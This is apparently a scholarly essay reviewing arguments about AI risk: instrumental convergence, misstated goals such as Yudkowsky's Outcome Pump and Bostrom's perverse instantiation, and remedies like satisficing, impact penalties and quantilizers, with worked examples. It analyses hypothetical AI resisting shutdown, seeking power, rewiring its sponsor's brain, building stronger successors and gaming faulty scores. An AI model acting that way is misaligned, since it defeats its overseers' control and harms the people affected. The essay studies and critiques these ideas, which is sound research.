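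Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that coherence of this kind does not imply goal-directedness. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. This robot has no use for money or computers. We can draw conclusions about resources from the theorem only if we also assume that the agent's preferences are about things that resources help to bring about.

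Shah's objection shows that dangerous goals cannot be derived from coherence alone. It weakens Omohundro's argument less, because he began with a system that already had goals in the world and used the theorem to argue that it would pursue them more consistently. But it does show how much his argument depends on his definition, since a system can satisfy the theorem without satisfying the definition.

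Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who were sympathetic to the risk arguments, had made much the same observation years earlier. They noted in *AI prediction case study 5* that one can explain any sequence of decisions as maximizing some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one. They divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They thought the weak claim was almost certainly true but found several gaps in the argument for the strong one.

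A system may have reasons not to make itself fully rational. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation, as Omohundro acknowledged, so the system would get only part of the benefit. Becoming a utility maximizer is also risky for a system that didn't start out as one. A maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, so a system that understands itself poorly could permanently lose things it values. Exploitation may also put little pressure on a system to become consistent. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't generally lose money to the same trick again and again, and an AI that was equally hard to cheat would have little reason to remove its last inconsistencies. Finally, a group of agents might agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion.

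Armstrong and his co-authors also tested the drives against human behavior. People have goals and are intelligent, yet many make no effort to become more rational, and some trade cognitive ability for pleasure. A reader replied that trading ability for pleasure isn't a counterexample, because rationality is supposed to be a means, and a sensible agent will give up some of a means for something it wants in itself. The reply seems right, but it also limits what the drives predict, because an agent may have a reason to improve itself and a better reason to do something else.

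These criticisms do apply to Omohundro's claim about almost every sufficiently powerful system. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that an incoherent system may not become coherent even when it tries. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace thought failed repairs like this were probably rarer than useful ones, but said she didn't know. Bales and colleagues also cite Peter Salib, who argues that an AI unable to control the goals of its improved successor may see self-improvement as dangerous. Omohundro had said that a system would deliberate carefully before modifying itself, but he assumed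 that it would usually find a safe way to do so.

### Useful systems that are barely agents

In 2019, Eric Drexler disputed the premise that advanced AI will be an agent at all. He described AI as a collection of bounded services, each of which performs a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and has no goal beyond that task. As Bales and colleagues summarize him, Drexler held that building advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. If he is right, Omohundro's argument could be valid, but nobody would need to build the machines it describes.

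Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long analysis of power-seeking AI, gives the usual reply that engineers may build goal-pursuing systems on purpose because they are so useful for complex tasks. An early attempt, Auto-GPT, gave ChatGPT internet access and other ways to interact with the world. Carlsmith also thinks that training a system to do complex tasks might produce goal pursuit even if engineers never intended it. Only this second possibility depends on what training produces, so it needs its own evidence. The first gives engineers only a motive for building agents, and even if they build some, people may still use services for most work.

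Grace objects that agency comes in degrees. No physical system can fully maximize utility, so she calls everything short of that a pseudo-agent. These range from thermostats through people towards a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She imagines a household robot near the low end, made of a vast number of if-then rules. It tidies the house reliably, but it doesn't search for new ways to make houses tidy and has no tendency to become more coherent. She argues that buyers might prefer such machines, since people often prefer employees who follow rules to ones who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

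The two-plan agent shows that a system can fall far short of maximizing utility and still choose the dangerous option. Grace's household robot avoids this because it never considers the second plan, so her objection holds only for systems that don't generate and compare such plans. Her stronger point is that nobody has measured how much goal-directedness a catastrophe would require. Bostrom's phrase "many intelligent agents" and Omohundro's "sufficiently powerful" leave that amount unspecified.

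Grace also points out that drastic action is worthwhile only for an agent that cares about the distant future. A player who wants to win the current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time acquiring resources to invest in better chess. Omohundro's 2013 robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible, which gives it a reason to stay switched on indefinitely. If its utility function covered only the current game, the robot might still resist being unplugged partway through, but it would have much less reason to rob a bank.

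### How much power an agent would pursue

Even if an AI system has long-term goals and considers dangerous plans, it may not seek power on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

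This objection applies directly to the word "implying" in Bostrom's thesis, where he infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization in a single step. The two-plan example has the same weakness. Suppose the agent subtracts a penalty c from the second plan's value because the plan harms people. It now takes that plan only if 0.9 − c is greater than 0.6, so any c above 0.3 stops it. If success is worth 100 instead of 1, c has to exceed 30. Thorstad calls the dangerous case "rapid swamping", in which the agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

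*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) applies related objections to formal results, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model and later theorems on optimal policies and power. Thorstad says that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems most directly establish a claim about trade-offs between values. The inequality v > u + Δ makes the trade-off explicit. If the agent cares enough about region i, Δ is large and the theorem no longer applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged this and concluded that designers should either avoid building powerful utility maximizers or choose goals that give the right incentives in regions where people live.

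Thorstad also thinks that many arguments describe an agent intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to represent the reasons against doing so. He reports asking GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. Its answer was no, with sensible reasons, which he takes as evidence that even existing systems have some moral understanding. Armstrong could accept this without changing his view, because the orthogonality thesis allows an agent to understand morality well without being motivated by it. A written answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how a system would act with real power. But Thorstad grants that an agent could understand morality without being motivated by it, and asks for an argument that this will happen. The orthogonality thesis can't provide one, because it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals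 are possible.

Bales and colleagues report a similar point from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long criticized these arguments. He argues that safety depends on the particular goals that future systems develop, and that human intentions, technical limits and training will all constrain those goals. A subgoal that is useful for most possible goals may be useless for the ones that engineers actually produce. But if an agent's final goals are open-ended and leave out most of what people care about, Omohundro's reasoning applies fully, even if the agent is only a moderately good planner.

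## Why a misstated goal was expected to give extreme results

Early writers on AI risk thought that nearly any goal a person could write down would leave out something people care about. They expected a powerful optimizer to turn that omission into a disaster rather than a slightly disappointing result.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, and it has no mind. If the user specifies heads and flips a coin, the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails, so the user sees heads.

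The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If outcome i would normally occur with probability pᵢ, and the device resets it with probability rᵢ, the user ends up there with probability

P(i) = pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

If the chance of a reset is 99 per cent after heads and 1 per cent after tails, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in. The Pump can't interpret English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump also has a Regret Button and resets nearly every future in which someone presses it, but a falling beam kills the user before they can press it. If the user forbids explosions, the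 mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

The Pump optimizes by selecting among physically possible futures, and its objective is distance from the centre of the building. It doesn't plan or learn, so facts about gradient descent don't apply to it. It also doesn't need a global optimum. Yudkowsky pointed out that a user can get outcomes that tend to score highly without knowing the best attainable score, and that the Pump breaks down if the request is too unlikely.

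The story does assume a good deal of optimization, though, because its ending requires the chance of avoiding a reset to rise steeply with distance. Suppose a firefighter who carries the mother 20 metres away is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws her 100 metres. If the chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to distance, the explosion gains only a factor of five, and the firefighter remains 2,000 times as likely. If that chance grows tenfold with every 10 metres, the explosion gains a factor of 100 million and becomes 10,000 times as likely as the firefighter. Yudkowsky didn't say how steep the user's function was.

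He said the failures get worse as the power used to grant the wish grows. A nuclear weapon would move the mother further than a gas explosion, and a still more powerful genie could fling her out of the Solar System. He also distinguished genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe. He nevertheless concluded, without qualification, that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A weak Pump is a counterexample, since it would probably have sent the firefighter. But a weak Pump is also of little use when a firefighter is unlikely to come, and a Pump strong enough to produce an improbable rescue can also produce improbable disasters.

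### Bostrom's smiles and Russell's variables

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considered a programmer looking for a utility function that represents happiness, so that an AI will promote it. He warned of perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies the goal as written in a way its makers never intended. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, describes this as a request being "most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways". An AI with the goal of making people smile could tell jokes, but it could also paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin. According to an account of the book published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, people overlook the second method because of biases and filters that an AI may lack.

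In Bostrom's example, the agent optimizes at run time, when it searches for plans. It only has to think of paralysis and rank it above jokes, although the word "most" suggests an optimum. It also has to be able to paralyse people who would resist, which is much harder. The reading guide accordingly notes that such failures can happen only if developers have succeeded well enough to build an "unprecedentedly competent agent".

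Bostrom gave another example, in which an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by doing good work, so it does. Later it can implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more fully and reliably. The AI now has more plans to compare, though its goal is the same and its method of comparing them needn't have improved. Good behaviour in a restricted setting may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent of this kind would behave with more options.

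In a short comment in 2014, Russell made the general point that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell didn't specify where the optimizing happens, so it could be in a planning agent, a training run or a program that schedules deliveries. By writing "often", he also allowed for cases where nothing goes wrong.

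### A park and a budget

Suppose a city asks an automated planner to divide a budget of 100 between a factory and a park. The planner scores each split only by the factory's output, which equals the money spent on the factory. It draws N splits at random, with every split equally likely, and carries out the one with the highest score.

N random points divide the range from 0 to 100 into N + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. The park gets what lies above the highest point, so on average it keeps

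100 ÷ (N + 1)

That leaves the park with 50 units when the planner looks at one split, 10 when it looks at nine, and 1 when it looks at 99. The best split for the factory leaves the park with nothing, and this planner never finds it. But a weak search is enough to do most of the damage, since going from one split to nine takes 40 units from the park, while going from 99 to a perfect search would take only one more.

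Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power shows the same pattern. A split that leaves the park with 10 is in the top tenth of all splits, so reaching it takes about 3.3 bits of optimization. Leaving the park with 1 takes about 6.6 bits, and each further bit halves the park's share. A planner that reasons about budgets would find such splits in far fewer tries than one that guesses.

Whether this counts as a disaster depends on what the residents want from the park. If a playground that takes 5 units gives them nearly everything they want, a planner that makes 19 draws does them little harm on average. If they need the whole park to grow food, even the first few draws do serious harm.

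### Where the example breaks down

The factory and the park compete for the same money. Suppose instead that each has its own budget, and that every plan sets the two amounts independently, at random between 0 and 100. The plan that is best for the factory then leaves the park with 50 on average, whether the planner considers one plan or a million. The score still omits the park, but choosing a plan with a higher score no longer tends to reduce the park's budget. If a good park increased output by keeping the factory's workers healthy, a planner that scored plans only on output would pay for the park.

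A variable omitted from the goal goes to an extreme only when something connects it to the score. Most of what people value has no such connection to a delivery scheduler's score. The early authors were thinking of agents with open-ended goals and the power to use almost any resource. Omohundro's argument is meant to show that, for those agents, everything made of matter and energy draws on the same limited supply. Without that step, it doesn't follow that an agent will destroy whatever its goal omits.

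The number of omitted things also matters. Yudkowsky's rescuer values the mother's life, her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. If a goal omits 20 valuable things, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of competing with the score, the chance that at least one competes is about 88 per cent. The complexity of human values therefore makes a bad result more likely, even if most omissions are harmless.

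Diminishing returns help less than one might expect. Suppose the factory's output is the square root of the money spent on it, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. More money still means more output, so the planner ranks the splits exactly as before and picks the same one. A ceiling does make a difference. If output stops rising once the factory has 60, all splits beyond that point tie, and a planner that breaks ties at random leaves the park with about 20 however long it searches. (Satisficing, in which an agent stops at "good enough", relies on this.)

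Diminishing returns also help when the score includes the park but gives it too little weight. Let x be the factory's share, and let a unit of benefit from the park count half as much as one from the factory. With constant returns the score is

x + ½(100 − x)

This is highest when the factory gets everything, so the park ends up with nothing even though the score includes it. With diminishing returns on both sides the score is

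√x + ½√(100 − x)

and the best split gives the park 20. If the park's weight is a tenth instead of a half, it gets about 1. A planner with such a score can tolerate moderate errors in the weights, but it still gives nothing to whatever the score leaves out.

Finally, searching may carry a penalty. If the planner loses one point of score per draw, its best policy is to make nine draws, which leaves the park with 10 on average. If it loses a hundredth of a point per draw, its best policy is to make 99, which leaves the park with 1. A planner that accounts for this penalty therefore does more damage as computing gets cheaper and the penalty shrinks, although it never has a reason to search for the optimum.

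### Knowing what people meant

The planner may know that the residents love their park. But a long-running objection to stories like Bostrom's is that only a stupid machine would behave this way. Richard Loosemore, a researcher on human-level AI, thought that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a compulsory dopamine drip would be too confused to threaten anyone. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that programmers have to write the goal before the AI is clever enough to interpret their intentions. He argued that the programmers' imperfect understanding still determines what the AI does once it understands them better than they understand themselves.

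Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, traced the stories about misstated goals to one kind of machine, which reasons with explicit statements about the world and has a separate goal system that makes it maximize expected utility. He said the stories also give this machine a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which it lets nothing count against a conclusion it has reached. Yet the machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it had to cut its searches short. Loosemore thought it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

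Loosemore expected the AI to turn into what he called a swarm relaxation system, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. The system's goals are spread across those constraints, so a single badly written line can't control its behavior. Loosemore counted about seven billion existing general intelligences of this kind, all of them people, and none of the logical kind.

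*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to him, says that Yudkowsky never relied on the doctrine. On Yudkowsky's view, the AI updates its beliefs in response to the protests and correctly concludes that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody built it to pursue what the programmers want. The budget example seems to me to settle this, at least for a planner of that type, because the residents' protests can change every belief the planner has without changing the score of any split.

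Loosemore had a better point about rules. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. A requirement to ask first rules out unapproved plans, whereas a term for approval in the AI's score can be outweighed by other terms. Somebody still has to define approval, and a planner could look for loopholes in the definition, but the requirement is still different from a score term, which is what the early stories mostly consider. Loosemore also objected more broadly that nobody need build a machine around one utility function. That objection is about the design of the running agent and doesn't depend on how well training works.

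### Barnett and Yudkowsky on the old argument

Language models revived the dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) distinguished between an AI that understands human values and a solution to what MIRI called the value identification problem. A solution would be a function that people can inspect and that gives the value of any outcome. An AI could understand human values but lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding alone wouldn't provide such a function.

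Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be difficult both to get a function that captures human value and to get an AI to care about maximizing it. He counted a function as adequate if it was about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He thought GPT-4 had shown that getting such a function was easier than they expected, because it answers ethical questions sensibly and usually does what its users intend, but he did not claim that it cares about human value.

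Barnett's evidence came largely from texts slightly later than the early period. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett read Bensinger's essay in the same way. The genie in that essay cares a great deal about the function its programmers wrote but not about what they had in mind.

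In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 post, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. The post's example was meant to show the algorithmic complexity of those values, meaning how much information it takes to specify them, and it didn't involve an AI. In a comment below the post, he guessed that the amount was more than a hundred bits and fewer than a billion, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. Whatever steers the system has to contain that much information, though Yudkowsky doesn't say in the post how hard it is to put it there. A system needs only accurate beliefs to predict what people would say about a burning building.

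Barnett replied that he had never attributed to MIRI, or to the post, the view that an AI would fail to understand human values. His essay confirms this, since he states there several times that he is not doing so.

The 2007 text supports Yudkowsky on the narrow point, because the Pump has no beliefs and so can't have mistaken ones. It also supports Barnett's use of it, because the user's trouble is that the stated wish doesn't capture the real one. The two disagree about how much a good statement of the wish would help. Barnett thinks it would reduce a hard problem to the simpler one of making an AI care about a particular function. Yudkowsky thinks the hard part would remain, because nobody knows how to make an AI care about any chosen thing.

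GPT-4's good behaviour is decent evidence that a trained system can interpret requests sensibly. It is much weaker evidence about systems that search hard for high-scoring outcomes, because a chatbot does little of that when it answers a question. One reply to Yudkowsky's comment allowed that he might always have expected the trouble to start far above GPT-4's level, and asked him to name the level. It proposed as a test case a model that follows instructions as intended, lets people shut it down, and is about as capable as a person in the top 1 per cent at long computer tasks. The request was fair, because it is hard to tell whether an argument about powerful optimization applies to a particular system until someone specifies how powerful the optimization must be.

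### Searching for the plan with the highest rating

Suppose someone used a language model's judgement as the Outcome Pump's function. The model's judgements might be as sensible as an ordinary person's and still give the highest score to one terrible plan in a million. A short search would probably miss such plans, but a long enough search would almost certainly find one, and would choose it if nothing else scored as high.

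In several posts in late 2022, Turner argued against building agents that do this kind of search, looking for whichever plan an evaluator rates highest, whether the evaluator is a utility function, a neural network or a simulated person. Any realistic evaluator makes mistakes on some inputs. An agent that seeks high ratings has a reason to find those inputs, even if the evaluator is improved, and a cleverer agent will be better at finding them.

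He contrasted two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One comes to care about working hard. The other cares about getting a high rating from his mental model of his mother, so a plan that gets a high rating through a flaw in that model is as good to him as one that involves studying. The first child also judges plans by what he cares about, but he has no interest in finding a plan that he would wrongly judge to be good.

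Turner's objection concerns what the finished agent searches for when it runs, so it would apply even to a hand-written planner that was never trained. A network need not pursue the objective it was trained on, so developers can score it with a faulty evaluator during training without producing an agent that searches for the evaluator's faults. Showing that training falls short of its optimum would neither strengthen nor weaken his objection.

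He therefore agrees with the early texts that a powerful search aimed at an imperfect score goes wrong, and he is if anything more pessimistic about repairing the score. But he disagrees that a capable agent has to work this way. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky's demand for an entire human morality applies to Outcome Pumps and agents built like them, but other agents might manage with values that are roughly right.

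Yudkowsky's 2007 post describes such an agent. He wrote that a person asked to rescue someone's mother might help or might pretend not to hear, but wouldn't even think of blowing up the building, because people don't consider plans they would rate as terrible. He used this to explain why wishes look safer than they are. Turner's first child plans in much the same way as this person.

A defender of the older argument can reply that this does people little harm partly because they consider so few plans. An agent that designs new medicines or runs a company has to consider many more, and its own values will lead it to misjudge some of them. Turner answers that an agent that cares about people can know this about itself and avoid searches likely to turn up such plans, as a sensible person avoids a persuasive swindler. That works only if the agent recognizes the risky searches in time and can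 do its work without them.

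## Proposals to make agents optimize less

If an agent does harm because it searches too hard for a high score, its designers could try to make it search less. Writers on AI risk were working on this by 2011. Their proposals are good evidence of what they feared, because people design remedies for what they think is dangerous.

### Accepting anything good enough

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a goal with a ceiling, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not make an AI satisfice. The AI could never be certain it had succeeded, since it might have hallucinated the paperclips or have false memories of making them, so it would quite possibly always assign a higher expected utility to continuing than to stopping. *Superintelligence 12*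 gives a version with only ten paperclips as an example of what Bostrom called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense.

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if the paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. Its expected utility is then the probability that they exist. If another round of checking would raise that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, the AI gains 0.0009 in expected utility by checking. Its utility function includes no penalty for checking, so it continues. A penalty of 0.001 per round would stop it, but only if its designers had included one, and the AI would still ignore any drawbacks they left out.

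Bostrom's objection assumes more optimization than the two-plan argument for seeking resources does. The agent has to act on differences in the fourth decimal place, and keep doing so as they get smaller. An agent that treated gains below 0.01 as ties would have no reason to continue once the remaining gains were that small. The objection therefore applies to an expected utility maximizer with a limited goal, but not to an agent that satisfices.

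*Mild optimization*, a page on Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky wrote about AI safety, also describes a real satisficer, an agent that may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This agent can stop early, but a policy with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold, even if it uses up a galaxy. Building a second AI that maximizes may meet it too. Armstrong had raised this worry in the title of a 2011 post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers". The definition of satisficing supports only the weaker claim that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. How often it would become one depends on how it picks among acceptable policies, which the definition doesn't specify.

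### Penalizing impact

Armstrong thought satisficing was unlikely to work, so in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) he tried to penalize an AI for changing the world. He started from the idea that if an AI has little impact, a world without it would look much the same. In his set-up, a "master" AI writes the code for a "disciple" AI and sends it down a wire. A random event X usually lets the code through (X = 1) but occasionally erases it (X = 0). The master forecasts the future in both cases and looks for code that makes

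utility − λ · Σ |P(W if X = 1) − P(W if X = 0)|

as large as possible. Here λ is the weight of the penalty, and the sum runs over groups W of similar worlds. Armstrong suggested grouping worlds by a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the number of cat pictures viewed each minute. The utility has a ceiling, for example at a thousand paperclips, so that a large enough penalty always outweighs it.

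One commenter thought this proposal would produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power, because keeping the world on its old course might take massive intervention. In another story from the discussion, an AI that only answers questions gives an answer that makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. A defender replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if utility lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a measure that assigns a penalty above 1 to massive intervention and below 1 to some useful actions. He was unsure whether a more generally useful version was possible.

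In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which is dated 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) sought a general concept of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was simple or dangerous. Armstrong also recognized that some jobs require a large impact. A low-impact AI that has to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid would have a reason not to save the planet, since saving it would have an enormous impact. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. If she is right, penalizing impact brings back some of the problem of specifying values that it was supposed to avoid.

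The impact penalty also leaves the agent maximizing. As Arbital points out, a low-impact AI would try as hard as it could to push its impact towards zero, and in doing so it might find a flaw in the impact measure.

### Sampling from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed changing how the agent chooses. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents her design, which she called a quantilizer, as a formal version of satisficing.

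A quantilizer starts with a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. γ might describe how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top fraction q, measured by their probability under γ. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ:

Q(a) = γ(a) ÷ q if action a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it isn't

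An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. When q is 1, the agent copies the base distribution, γ. As q approaches 0, the agent approaches a maximizer limited to actions that have nonzero probability under γ. At q = 0.01, it exerts about 6.6 bits of optimization power, if γ represents what would happen by chance.

Suppose an AI has to make money on the stock market, and the base distribution γ covers 100 equally likely trading plans. The most profitable plan would crash the market, but the utility function doesn't account for that harm. A maximizer chooses that plan every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten most profitable plans, so it causes the crash one time in ten.

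The general guarantee takes two steps to prove. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does but the utility function omits, and suppose c(a) is never negative. Nobody has to know what c is. By the definition of the quantilizer, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) · Σ γ(a)c(a)

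The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ. If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, expected cost is the probability of disaster. With q = 0.01, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under γ has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the quantilizer. The chance reaches that bound only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 per cent, and it may be zero if disasters generally score badly.

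The bound also applies to delegation. If a person would build a maximizer once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten million. Armstrong's worry about satisficers therefore applies much less to quantilizers, provided that building a maximizer is rare under γ.

Taylor proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Suppose a rule keeps expected cost within 1/q times the base level for every possible c. Because c could assign a cost to any one action and none to the others, the rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. Within that limit, an agent maximizes expected utility by giving each action the most probability allowed, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

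A planner that draws N options and takes the best, like the one in the budget example, has a similar guarantee. It can only choose an action it has drawn, so no action is more than N times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw. A search of 100 draws therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Taylor deliberately made the weakness of the search a setting and proved how much safety it provides.

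### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is useful only if actions drawn from γ rarely lead to disaster. If one in 50 does, the bound on the probability of disaster for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden costs. Suppose half of them do 1,000 units of unseen good and half do 1,000 units of unseen harm, so that they balance out on average. If the harmful half ranks higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 1,000 units of harm every time. The theorem still holds, because the average harm under γ was 500 and the quantilizer has only doubled it. But the quantilizer never takes the beneficial actions that made γ acceptable.

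Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the design gives the best guarantee. He split the designer's real aim into the score U that the agent receives and a hidden part that it doesn't. If the hidden part can only subtract, and subtracts at most k on average when people demonstrate the task, then the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

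(its expected U) − k ÷ q

No other strategy has a better guarantee in this case. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either maximizing or copying people gives a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only copying people gives any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, he doubted that a fully general, autonomous task would meet the condition, but thought the question was still open for narrower tasks.

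Taylor showed that repeated use is also a problem. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the factors of 1/q multiply, so when q is 0.01, a series of three actions can become a million times as likely as under γ. The bound then gives no protection against a disaster that requires all three actions and has a one-in-a-million chance under γ. If the harms from each decision add up, the total stays within 1/q times the base level. In Taylor's example of harms that don't add up, a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the two choices are equally likely under γ. Another computer records the choices as 0s and 1s, and after a million of them it runs the record as a program. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under γ, but the resulting program could be a hostile AI.

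The agent can avoid this by quantilizing its whole plan at once, at some loss of performance. In another of Taylor's examples, the agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, with q = 0.125. Choosing the numbers separately scores about 1.88 on average and allows 64 times the base cost, while choosing them as a pair scores about 1.67 and allows only 8 times. The loss grows over a long series of decisions, because the agent makes only one limited selection for the whole series.

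The limit on harmful actions also applies to useful ones. If a person would write down a cure for some cancer once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten billion. Finding the cure reliably would take a q of around one in a trillion, which would allow up to a trillion times the expected harm of the person's own actions. Designers can sometimes make good actions more common, for example by leaving steel and simple machinery next to an AI that has to make one paperclip, but they can't do the same for an unknown cure.

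Carey also tested the design in three simulated games, giving each agent a faulty score. A car earned points for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, and a one-legged robot earned them for leaning forward instead of for hopping along. A pinball player earned points in the usual way, but it could collect them indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey didn't want. In all three games, agents trained to maximize the score exploited the fault, while the quantilizers, neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human games, did better at the real task.

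The results were less impressive against networks that copied all the human games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than these networks in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. Only pinball met the condition for the theorem, but quantilization did not do best there. The amount of data may partly explain this, since 1 per cent of the games is about 38 for hopping, 9 for the car and 4 for pinball.

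### Extremes and mild optimization

*Edge instantiation*, an Arbital page that Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, explains why he expected simple remedies to fail. The term means the tendency of a utility function's maximum to lie at an extreme that people would find bizarre. In the page's example, an agent asked to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to move the rest. If its score stops rising at four buckets of water, it keeps refilling the cauldron to make success more certain, like Bostrom's paperclip maker.

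These claims are about a maximum, and a critic can fairly say that a weaker search might never reach it. The page partly allows for this by describing the problem as much less severe for less advanced agents. It also claims that a satisficer isn't safe if any stage of its thinking maximizes. For instance, the component that suggests plans might minimize its own use of disk space and so happen to favour the flood. That is possible, but the page gives no reason to expect the destructive plan to be the one that saves disk space.

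The Arbital page *Mild optimization* is undated, but it discusses Taylor's quantilizer, so it was probably written in 2015 or later. It describes an AI that paints one car pink when asked and then stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The page treats mild optimization as an unsolved problem, mainly because a mild agent might build a stronger one to save effort. A mild agent therefore shouldn't deliberately create strong optimizing processes, inside itself or in its environment, even when doing so is easy. Another Arbital entry calls for a new kind of decision rule on the grounds that "Maximization isn't possible for bounded agents".

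An author who wrote that probably did not believe that real machines reach the global optimum. These remedies all change the running agent and leave the training process alone. Armstrong's penalty changes what the agent maximizes, satisficing and quantilizing change how it chooses, and Taylor's q lets designers set how strongly it optimizes. These writers worried about a running agent's search, and they thought its strength could in principle be adjusted. But they assumed that building a capable agent would naturally produce strong search, and that weakening it would take work.

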